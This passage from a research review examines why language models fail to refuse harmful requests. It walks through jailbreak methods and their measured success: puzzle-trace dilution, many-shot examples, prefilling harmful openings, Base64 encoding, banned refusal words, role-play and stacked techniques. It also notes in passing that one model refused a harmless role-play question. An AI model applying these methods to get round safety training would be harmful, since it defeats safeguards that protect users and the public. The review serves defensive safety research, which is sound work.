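The ratio compares a head's attention to the request with its attention to the puzzle and leaves out the trace, so it stays the same if a longer trace reduces both by the same proportion. Suppose a head gives 4% of its weight to the request and 20% to the puzzle's text, a ratio of 0.2. If a longer trace halves both weights, to 2% and 10%, the ratio is still 0.2. It falls only if the weight on the request shrinks relative to the weight on the puzzle. A fall therefore suggests a change in what the model attends to rather than a by-product of having more tokens.

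The fall is also modest and covers only a small part of the range over which the refusal signal weakened, so extrapolating from 4,000 tokens to 47,000 would be a guess.

The last internal experiment switched off attention heads in layers 15 to 35. The researchers ranked the heads by how consistently their attention ratio fell as the trace grew. Switching off six of the selected heads weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random ones, and the selected heads in the earlier layers mattered more than those in the later layers. (The paper's text describes a selection of 60 heads, but its charts show the removal of six.)

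The comparison with random heads makes it likely that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but it doesn't show that they fail during an attack. Removing a head eliminates its entire contribution, while a head whose attention ratio falls by a sixth might still contribute most of what it normally does. The test again measured the strength of the signal, not the number of refusals, so it's unclear whether removing the heads would have changed any answers.

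### Is length the cause?

The high success rates don't establish whether length itself weakens refusals, because the attack changed several things at once. Repeated revision selects wording that works on a particular model, and that wording may work for reasons other than its length. The finished prompts also merge the request with the puzzle, so answering the request looks like the last step in solving the puzzle.

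The paper prints one such prompt, aimed at a GPT-5 model. The prompt uses milder business vocabulary in place of the terms that would identify the harmful request, and much of the model's answer would pass for advice on confidentiality at work. In this example at least, the disguise could explain why the model didn't refuse, regardless of how long it reasoned.

One experiment did vary the reasoning while attacking a single model, testing GPT-5-mini on 50 HarmBench requests at three levels of reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The rate did not rise steadily with effort, as it should have if longer reasoning were the main cause, and with 50 requests, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

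The result doesn't rule out an effect of length either. The researchers point out that the effort setting and the visible length of the reasoning are related but distinct. In the printed example, the model also wrote out its solution to the puzzle in the answer, before the harmful part. A model at minimal effort might do the same, so a good deal of puzzle-solving would follow the request at every setting.

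A cleaner test would keep the wording of finished prompts fixed and vary the length of the puzzle trace supplied before the model continues to an answer. The measurements on Qwen3-14B used nearly this design. They lack only an attack success rate at each length, which would connect the refusal signal to the model's behavior.

### Evidence that more reasoning helps

Nine months before the puzzle attack appeared, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reported the opposite trend in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. ("Inference-time compute" means the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training.) They varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning before answering, and did not train the models against the attacks.

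Many of the tests used harmless goals. For example, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text pushing it to answer 42. The attacks worked better as the attacker's text grew, but for any fixed amount of text, their success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more.

More reasoning also helped the models resist real jailbreaks. The researchers combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 requests that OpenAI's policies forbid, and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses to each request. The scores improved almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

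Forty human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) then tried to get forbidden answers from o1-preview, without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. The researchers also tested the prompts that had worked at one level on the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
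| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts against the highest level of reasoning as against the lowest. The bottom row probably exaggerates the difference, because level 1 was tested only on prompts that had worked against more reasoning, and level 5 only on prompts that had worked against less. The number of attempts changed little between levels 2 and 4, so the benefit doesn't increase steadily.

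More reasoning did not help against an automated attacker that could rewrite each request up to 25 times. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in what counts as harmful. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose and asked for general information on the topic. The judge counted answers to these requests as successful attacks, but the model's policies arguably allowed them, in which case longer reasoning would give the model no reason to refuse.

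Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of each model's reasoning trace by cutting it off at a limit or adding a word that prompted the model to continue. When the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of unauthorised instructions hidden in its input, up from about 35%. It also kept a secret that appeared in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%.

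Refusals of plainly worded harmful requests hardly changed as reasoning grew longer. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length, even at 160 times the original limit. This is hard to reconcile with the pilot on s1-32B, where compliance rose from 27% to 80%. The pilot used a different model and lengthened the reasoning by changing the prompt, so the instruction to reason at length may have mattered more than the length itself.

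When Wu and colleagues judged the trace instead of the answer, they also found that the share of harmful requests for which the trace stayed free of harmful content fell by 20 to 40 points as the limit rose. Each additional token is another chance for harmful content to appear, much as each additional attempt raised the cumulative success rates described earlier. A model can therefore refuse in its answer and still reveal harmful information in its reasoning, if the user can read it. In refusal dilution, by contrast, the answer itself complies.

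### What the reasoning is about

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to, because the models were reasoning about different things. In the tests where more reasoning clearly helped open models, the prompt stated a rule, such as not to follow instructions found in the data. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models having time to recognise and apply the rule. In the puzzle attack, most of the additional reasoning is about a grid or a number pattern, so a model could write 40,000 tokens without considering whether it should answer the request.

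Zaremba and colleagues had already seen signs of this. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs with a typical amount. They call this "nerd sniping", where the model gets caught in long, unproductive lines of thought. Their automated attacker sometimes found a "distraction attack", which got the model to use up its reasoning on matters other than the rules. More reasoning still helped on average. The extra length may not have caused the failures in the longest runs, since a confusing prompt could cause both the long trace and the mistake.

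Prompts that made a model reason less also made o1-mini considerably easier to mislead, and o1-preview somewhat easier. An attacker can therefore gain by cutting useful reasoning short as well as by adding useless reasoning, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how carefully a model has checked a request.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that the content of a reasoning trace matters in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They took 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, refused every time. They then steered the model against refusal by subtracting the refusal direction from its activations, and varied what happened to the trace.

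| Trace | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering | No | 48% |

Steering worked much less well with the original trace in place than with no trace, so the trace must have helped maintain the refusal. In the last row, replacing the trace with one written under steering reversed nearly half of the refusals, even with no steering during the answer. The request and the model's weights were unchanged.

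In the examples the researchers read, the original traces included ethical reasons for refusing that were missing from the steered ones. They didn't check whether this held for every trace, or whether deleting the ethical reasons would have the same effect as steering. All the results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

The findings of Yang and colleagues may also explain why a trace helped this model refuse, while s1-32B complied less when it had almost no trace. Yang's team chose requests that the model refused, so every original trace had led to a refusal, whereas the traces of s1-32B led to compliance about half the time. A trace seems to push the answer towards the conclusion it was leading to, and the effect seems to grow as more of the trace is included. If so, a puzzle trace is dangerous mainly because it leads towards finishing the task, and the harmful request is the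 last part of that task.

Reasoning may help a model more if it could already refuse well. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra inference-time compute added more robustness to models that were more robust to begin with, and that differences in model size did not explain this. The paper proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. If so, reasoning would help little when a request is merged with an unfamiliar puzzle. This explanation depends on gaps in training, so it could hold even if the puzzle drew no attention away from the request.

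### A request in a long document

Researchers can use long documents to test the effect of length without reasoning traces. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added long, harmless, model-written text to 80 harmful requests from HarmBench. The text was on the same topic as the request but didn't contain the answer. For comparison, they tested many-shot jailbreaking, which uses invented examples of compliance.

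| Model | Success without added text | Long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

The long text clearly helped the attacker on Llama and Qwen. The rise on Gemini was about five more requests out of 80, which could be chance. Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but it also gave fewer successful answers, apparently because it had trouble completing the task. Counting only refusals would have made the attack look effective on Mistral too.

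When Shah and colleagues gave Llama irrelevant text instead of related text, in equally long prompts, the success rate rose much less. This is evidence against their conclusion that the length of the context is itself a main cause of the loss of safety. They suggest that a model attends little to irrelevant text, so only related text draws attention away from the request. That may be right, but related text also changes what the request looks like. The passages read like textbook or encyclopaedia entries, and the prompt presented them as the basis for the answer, so a harmful question could look like part of a lesson, much as it does in a virtual scenario.

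The position of the request also made a large difference. With about 20,000 tokens of text, the attack worked best when the request came first. As the request moved towards the end, Llama refused steadily more often and gave fewer harmful answers. Qwen gave the fewest refusals and the fewest harmful answers when the request was in the middle. It seems to have overlooked the request there, so it neither refused nor helped.

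Total length was the same in each position, so it can't explain the difference, but the amount of text between the request and the answer may. This amount is large in the puzzle attack, where the trace comes after the prompt, and in the attack by Upadhayay and colleagues, where the model wrote out the results of the tasks before it answered the question. Shah's team suggests that the gap could matter because refusals in safety training usually come directly after a harmful request, so models may not have learned to refuse one that appeared many pages earlier.

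The results for agents are less consistent. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful and harmless multi-step tasks that required software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusals started at about 80% and fell, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but only by half according to its discussion of the results. GPT-5 kept refusing most tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then more as the prompt approached the model's input limit.

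GPT-4.1-nano refused more with longer inputs, although all four models should have refused less if length alone diluted the refusal signal. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. A model that has lost track of a task may say that it can't help, and a judge may count that as a refusal.

Grok's fall is also hard to interpret as a loss of safety, because its scores on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, which suggests it could no longer do the tasks at all, harmful or not. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. Padding before the task description did less damage than padding after it, which again suggests that the distance between a request and the response matters, though in this experiment the distance impaired harmless tasks as well as refusals.

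Hadeliya and colleagues also tried padding made of other task descriptions, which is closer to a distracting task than random tokens are. On GPT-4.1-nano, this padding lowered performance on harmful tasks the most, and coherent prose lowered it the least. On Grok, the type of padding made little difference. Adding unrelated tasks this way would therefore not have helped an attacker who wanted an agent to complete a harmful task, since the agent became worse at completing it. Some agents also began a task before refusing, so they may have taken a harmful step that an ordinary refusal rate wouldn't show.

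### Many examples of compliance

Many-shot jailbreaking also needs a very long prompt, but it works through the prompt's content. Language models pick up patterns from their input, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt shows the bread model answering a hundred questions about cakes and pastries that it should have refused, each answer is evidence of how the assistant in this conversation behaves, so the model will probably answer the next question too.

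The effect grows predictably with the number of examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits the attack to Anil and colleagues, who found that it worked on models from several developers, and confirms one of their results on Llama-3.1 8B. If p is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, and n is the number of examples, then approximately

−log p = C × n^(−a)

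where C and a are positive constants. This is a power law, so multiplying the number of examples by ten always divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that −log p is 2 with 10 examples and that each tenfold increase halves it. The probability of the answer is then e⁻² ≈ 14% with 10 examples, e⁻¹ ≈ 37% with 100, and e^(−0.5) ≈ 61% with 1,000.

When a model refuses less as the prompt gets longer, it may be copying examples in the prompt, rather than refusing less because its attention to the harmful request is diluted. In arithmetic experiments, Zaremba and colleagues filled a passage that o1-mini had to ignore with examples of wrong answers, such as the correct result multiplied by seven. More examples made the model more likely to copy the pattern, even though the task involved no harmful request and no refusal.

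With the multiplied answers, the attack's success also depended on how much the model reasoned. With very little reasoning, the attack failed, apparently because the model couldn't work out what the examples had in common. With somewhat more, it succeeded more often, but with more still, its success fell towards zero because the model saw that it should ignore the attacker's pattern.

The many-shot attack worked less than 5% of the time against o1-mini and o1-preview when the harmful requests were plainly worded. Putting the requests in the past tense raised the success rate to as much as 25%, although some of those answers were general accounts of a topic that broke no rule. In Shah's comparison, many-shot prompts roughly doubled the success rate on Llama and Gemini and made no real difference on Qwen. On Mistral, they cut the rate from 58% to 12.5%, so a long prompt full of harmful examples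 can evidently work less well than the request alone.

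## Gaps in safety training as an explanation

A model may answer a harmful request inside a story or a list of tasks because it never learned to refuse in those contexts. The bread model's training would have paired many plain questions about baking with refusals, but it may not have included a refusal halfway through a list of addition problems.

The usual form of this explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes that safety training fails in two ways. One is competing objectives, where safety training conflicts with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions or continuing a text plausibly. The other is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't carry over to some inputs the model can understand. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can pick up an ability without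 learning to refuse harmful requests that use it.

### Testing the two failures

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic harmful answer or unclear. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model did the harmless part of the prompt and declined the rest. With no jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

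To study competing objectives, the researchers compared two attacks with altered versions of the same prompts. One attack told the model to begin with an innocent-sounding sentence that promised to help. Few texts follow such a sentence with a refusal, so pretraining makes the model less inclined to refuse after writing it. This attack succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when the required opening was only a greeting. It never worked on Claude. The other attack banned words that refusals usually contain, and succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4 and 16% on Claude. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, neither model gave a harmful answer.

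The altered prompts asked for about as much work as the originals, so the content of the instructions probably made the difference. But the samples are small, and the drop from 22% to 6% was from seven requests to two.

For mismatched generalisation, they used Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. When both the request and the answer had to be in Base64, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded only 3% of the time, and 91% of the answers were unclear, because the model mostly couldn't read Base64. The weakness appeared only in the models that could use Base64, as the explanation predicts.

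Another result fits this explanation less well. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and gave a harmful answer 9% of the time. Its refusals mostly carried over to encoded requests, but they failed much more often when the answer had to be encoded too. An ordinary refusal in English would have disobeyed the instruction to encode the answer, so competing objectives may have contributed to a result that is usually attributed to mismatched generalisation.

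Wei and colleagues could not see what data OpenAI and Anthropic had used for safety training, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. It is easy to argue in a circle by inferring from a model's answer that its training didn't cover such prompts, then using that gap to explain the answer. To avoid this, researchers have to know what the training contained, or change it and see what happens.

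### Stories and lists of tasks

Virtual scenarios fit the competing-objectives explanation well. In the story of the old baker, instruction-following and pretraining both favour staying in character, and only safety training favours a refusal. The most successful role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tested worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also gave the model detailed instructions and a fixed way to begin its answers, so the role alone may not fully explain its success. Safety training may also have included few stories, in which case both failures apply.

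Wei and colleagues class distracting tasks under mismatched generalisation. They list "many random requests written in a row" among the inputs that models can handle but safety training probably didn't cover. Their version asked for three unrelated pieces of writing and told the model to answer the harmful request partway through one of them. It succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude.

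In another of their prompts, the model also had to write three unrelated pieces, all poems, but give the harmful answer separately, in prose. This prompt succeeded only 12% of the time on both models. The prompts differ in several ways, but they had the same number of extra tasks, so load doesn't obviously explain the gap. Where the model had to put the harmful answer may have mattered more.

Competing objectives could also contribute. Developers also train models not to refuse harmless requests, and a prompt with ten additions and one question about bread is mostly harmless. The model should do the additions and decline the question, but it may not have learned to do this if it was trained only on complete refusals and complete answers.

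If gaps in safety training explain these jailbreaks, the model could give the recipe even with plenty of capacity to spare, whereas the capacity hypothesis requires the additions to use up something that the safety check needs. The question about bread could also keep its full share of attention. The model could even detect that the request is harmful and comply anyway, if nothing in its training connected harm in that setting with a refusal.

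### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this combination inside Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the fixed marker that follows it and prompts the model to begin its answer. When the marker was removed, refusals of plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2.

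At each place, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused (μ) and for harmless requests that it accepted (ν). They then scored any other request with activation h by

s = cos(h, μ) − cos(h, ν)

A positive score means that the request looks more like the harmful requests the models refused. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the models wrongly accepted still mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that they wrongly refused scored as harmless. At the end of the marker, the scores instead matched whether the models went on to refuse. The models seem to detect harm at the end of the instruction and determine whether to refuse at the end of the marker.

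To check that these are different signals, the researchers computed a direction from each and added it to the activations for harmless requests. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

They then changed the task so that the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed how the model judged the request, while the refusal direction seems to have made it more likely to use the words of a refusal, whatever the question.

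Zhao and colleagues also applied the harmfulness score to jailbreaks that had worked. The table gives the share that still scored as harmful.

| Model | Appended string | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Appended strings almost always left the harmfulness signal in place, so those jailbreaks must have worked by weakening refusal. Persuasion often lowered the harmfulness signal. Templates surround the request with ready-made text. On the two Llama models, every successful template left the signal above the threshold, but on Qwen2 nearly half of the successful templates did not. Some of the high scores may come from the template's wording, since a template full of talk about breaking rules could score as harmful with any request inside it. Testing this would require putting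 harmless requests in the same templates.

Liu and colleagues found that most jailbreak templates circulating in 2023 involved some pretending, but Zhao's team doesn't report role-play separately. The clearest evidence on role-play is still the DAN result in *HARC*, where only the refusal signal weakened as the model processed the prompt. Fiction that only assigns a role therefore seems to weaken mainly the refusal signal. A scenario that also gives the request a respectable purpose is closer to persuasion and may weaken both signals.

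Much less is known about distracting tasks. The study of long puzzle traces measured a single direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, so it can't separate recognizing harm from refusing. The programming-task attack in *HARC* weakened the signals for both, but it also disguised the request. When a plainly worded harmful question is placed among unrelated sums, this account predicts that the harmfulness signal at the end of the question will remain.

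### A few words deep

If safety training has gaps, one of them may be in the answer rather than the prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared a safety-trained model with its original pretrained version at every token of the answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

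D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give to each possible next token v. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original bread model begins an answer with "I" 10% of the time and the trained one does so 99% of the time, because its refusals begin with "I can't help with that". If we group all other first tokens together, D = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.2. If both models give the same probabilities once a recipe is under way, D is zero there. In the real Llama-2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

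The first few words of a response can account for much of a model's safe behaviour. The pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal and let the model continue, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. So training could make a model look safe just by making it likely to start with such words.

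The weakness of this shortcut follows from how a model writes. If h is a harmful answer to request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

Safety training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, the chance that the model starts an answer. If the bread model starts a recipe once in a thousand requests but always finishes one it has started, users who ask plainly will almost never get a recipe, but anyone who can write the first words of the answer for the model will always get one.

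Prefilling means supplying the first words of a model's answer. On the safety-trained Llama-2, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and prefilling 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training leaves this gap. First, people who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

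Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill.

The same researchers could restore refusals by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. With the marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The harmful text was still in the context, and the marker gave the model slightly more to read. Refusal seems to depend on the model being at the point where it was trained to refuse, the start of its turn, which the marker recreates.

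### Answers that begin with harmless work

A distracting task can move the harmful part of an answer past this point without any prefilling. If the bread model works through ten long additions before it reaches the question about the loaf, it has written hundreds of harmless tokens by then. A refusal at the first token would have been wrong, since the user had asked for a sum. When the recipe is due, what matters is no longer p(h₁ | x) but

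p(h₁ | x, b)

where b is the text of the completed additions. Safety training may have reduced only the first of these probabilities.

This would explain why it mattered where the harmful answer came in the prompts with three pieces of writing. It would also explain why, after a DeepInception story, most models became stricter when the next harmful request came in a new message, because the model starts a new reply to each message and can refuse at the start of it.

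The prefilling experiments don't establish this because all their prefills were harmful. A harmful prefill takes the model past the opening, but it also makes the model appear to have agreed already. Ten correct sums only take it past the opening. The greeting that Wei and colleagues used as a control suggests that an innocent opening may have little effect without a promise to help, but one word is too short to show what hundreds of tokens would do. An experiment could settle the question by having the model write harmless text of various lengths before it reaches the same plainly worded request.

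### Training the model to refuse in these settings

If the problem is a gap in training, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests inside stories and lists of tasks should restore its refusals, even if the prompts stay just as long and demanding. To test this fully, researchers would train the model on some kinds of scenario and task, then test it on others. They would also include harmless requests in the same settings to check whether the model had merely learned to refuse anything unusual.

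Qi and colleagues similarly used training to address the gap after the opening of a response. They trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which, half the time, an answer begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. Prefilling then succeeded only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time, and the model stayed about as useful on ordinary instructions, where its win rate went from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also helped against attacks it had not included, reducing the success rate of GCG on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%.

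The repair became less effective as the harmful text grew longer. Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 9B model trained in the same way and found that after 500 tokens of harmful text it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set. The original model almost never refused, so this is a large improvement, but it suggests that the training extended protection further into the answer without making it complete. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages on pairs of better and worse answers also affects later tokens more than the standard method does. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers, its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

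Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, which provides an early natural experiment. Of the four role-play prompts they took from a public website, three never worked on Claude and the other worked 9% of the time. Under two of the role-play prompts, Claude also failed to answer a harmless question about a mythical creature, so it had apparently learned to reject the role-play itself as well as harmful requests. The training evidently didn't carry over to distracting tasks, which succeeded slightly more often on Claude than on GPT-4.

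Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, show that a model can also get better at refusing harmful requests framed as role-play without training on such requests. They identified the neurons on which a model's refusals most depended and switched them off a few at a time, while training the model to keep preferring safe answers. This made other parts of the network learn to refuse. They then switched the original neurons back on. The training data contained no examples written as jailbreaks. After training, they tested the model on 440 harmful requests, using ten ways of rewording or framing them.

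| Model | Role-play, before | Role-play, after | Average of all ten, before | Average of all ten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20.7% | 6.8% | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 36.4% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 34.5% | 22.0% | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.0% | 7.0% | 68.8% | 27.2% |

The role-play prompts were the same before and after the new training, so the models refused more often under an unchanged load. This is evidence against the view that load alone determines whether a refusal fails. It doesn't show that a lack of role-play examples caused the original problem, since the new training didn't include any. Qwen3 4B became very resistant to role-play but still answered 58% of requests that included an expert's supposed endorsement. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found little or no rise in refusals of harmless prompts containing words like "kill", but those prompts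 weren't role-plays, so the models may still have become more likely to refuse harmless fiction.

Refusals of role-play attacks can also help a model resist other types of attack. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) added examples of one type of attack at a time to Llama-3 8B's prompt as a defence, then scored the model's resistance from 0 to 1. Role-play attacks never succeeded against the undefended model, but examples of them were the second most effective defence of the ten types tested, scoring 0.890. Appended strings were the most successful attack, at 62%, but ranked seventh as a defence. Refusals increased even though the added examples gave the model more text to process. However, examples in a prompt may not have the same effect as training on them, and a model that refused everything would apparently have scored well.

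Combinations of techniques may be the hardest case for this kind of repair. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can defeat it together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. The older results on Claude v1.3 fit this hypothesis. Dictating the opening of the answer never worked, banning the words of refusal worked 16% of the time, and Base64 worked 38% of the time. A prompt that combined all three worked 66% of the time, more than the sum of the three separate rates. A model trained to refuse in stories, and separately in lists of tasks, might therefore still answer when a prompt puts a list of tasks inside a story.

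## Whether models have a limited capacity that other tasks use up

The remaining explanation, the capacity hypothesis, is that a model uses the same limited resource to check for harm and to do other tasks, so enough other work leaves too little for the check. The idea comes from research on people.

### Load and dual tasks in people

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988, starts from the limits of working memory, where people hold and process the information they are using. Its main distinction, as Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) summarise it in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, is between intrinsic and extraneous load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of a task, so a long problem with many steps has more of it than a simple sum. Extraneous load comes from how the task is presented, and surrounding a clear question with irrelevant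 text increases it. According to *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), which applies the theory to language models, people become overloaded when the two together exceed the capacity of working memory.

To find out whether two tasks compete for the same resource, psychologists have people do them separately and then together. In one version, the operation span task, participants check a calculation, memorise a word, repeat this several times and then recall the words. Adding a second task also changes what participants see, so a fair test needs a control in which they see the second task but don't have to do it. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, put arithmetic between the words of a sentence and then asked a question about the sentence. On implausible sentences, their 14 participants scored 92% without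 the arithmetic, 84% when they could ignore it and 75% when they had to solve it. Nearly half of the 17-point drop therefore came from the cluttered text rather than from solving the arithmetic.

### The hypothesis as a formula

Researchers who apply this idea to jailbreaks treat the sums or the story as one task and the check for harm as the other. Huang and colleagues, for example, propose that a heavily loaded model may skip the check.

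Some versions of the capacity hypothesis treat attention as the limited resource. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* compares working memory to a model's "attention budget", and attention weights do add up to one. But this makes the hypothesis the same as the lost-attention explanation. To be a separate explanation, it needs a resource that could run short even when the request keeps its full share of attention.

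Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMBIT*, give the simplest formal version, alongside a jailbreak for models that take images as well as text. They subtract the resources that a prompt x takes up from the model's total, and what remains is available for safety:

R_safety = R_total − R_task(x)

Safety becomes unreliable when R_safety falls below a threshold τ. The probability of a safe response is

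P(safe | x) = σ(R_total − R_task(x) − τ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bread model has 10 units in total and a threshold of 4. If the question about the loaf takes up 2 units by itself, then z = 4 and the model refuses 98% of the time. If additions to the question bring the total to 6 units, the model refuses 50% of the time, and at 9 units it refuses 5% of the time.

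Nobody has measured any of these terms. Hu and colleagues describe the total as a capacity limited by the context window and by computation, but they give it no unit and call the formula "conceptual". Refusal rates alone could not determine these values, because a total of 10 with a threshold of 4 predicts the same rates as a total of 100 with a threshold of 94.

The formula also assumes that the task gets all the capacity it needs and safety gets what is left. One could just as easily write a formula in which the safety check comes first and the model makes mistakes in its sums instead.

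Some results in *GAMBIT* don't fit the formula. Under the formula, an extra puzzle step should increase R_task and make jailbreaks more likely, but adding one lowered the success rate from 88.00% to 75.33% on requests about self-harm and from 64.67% to 42.00% on requests about animals. The researchers suggest that the step may have made the harmful instruction harder to follow. That is plausible, but the formula has no term for the model's ability to answer. In another comparison, a game-like framing raised success on the self-harm requests from 40.67% to 69.33%. The researchers attribute this to load, but the framing also gave the model a goal that conflicted with refusing.

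### What could run out

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all these models, does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whatever the surrounding text. A longer prompt gets more computation in total, and a model gets more still by writing more tokens before its answer. So ten additions don't take computation away from the bread question the way mental arithmetic might take a person's attention away from reading.

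Models do have other limits. The number of layers is fixed, so a model can do only so many steps in sequence before it produces the next token. The list of numbers that represents a token also has a fixed length and can hold only so much information. If a model needs most of its layers to make out a garbled word, few remain to recognise that the request is harmful. This narrower version of the hypothesis is plausible when the model has to decode and judge the same tokens, but less so when the request is in plain words and the sums have their own tokens.

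A general shortage of capacity should make harmful answers worse too, just as added tasks made ordinary answers worse in the experiments by Upadhayay and colleagues. Refusal may simply be more fragile than other abilities, but a shortage of capacity does not explain why it would be.

In many papers, researchers also reason in a circle. They conclude that a model was overloaded because it complied with a request in a complicated prompt, then use overload to explain why it complied. To avoid this, they would have to measure load without looking at refusals.

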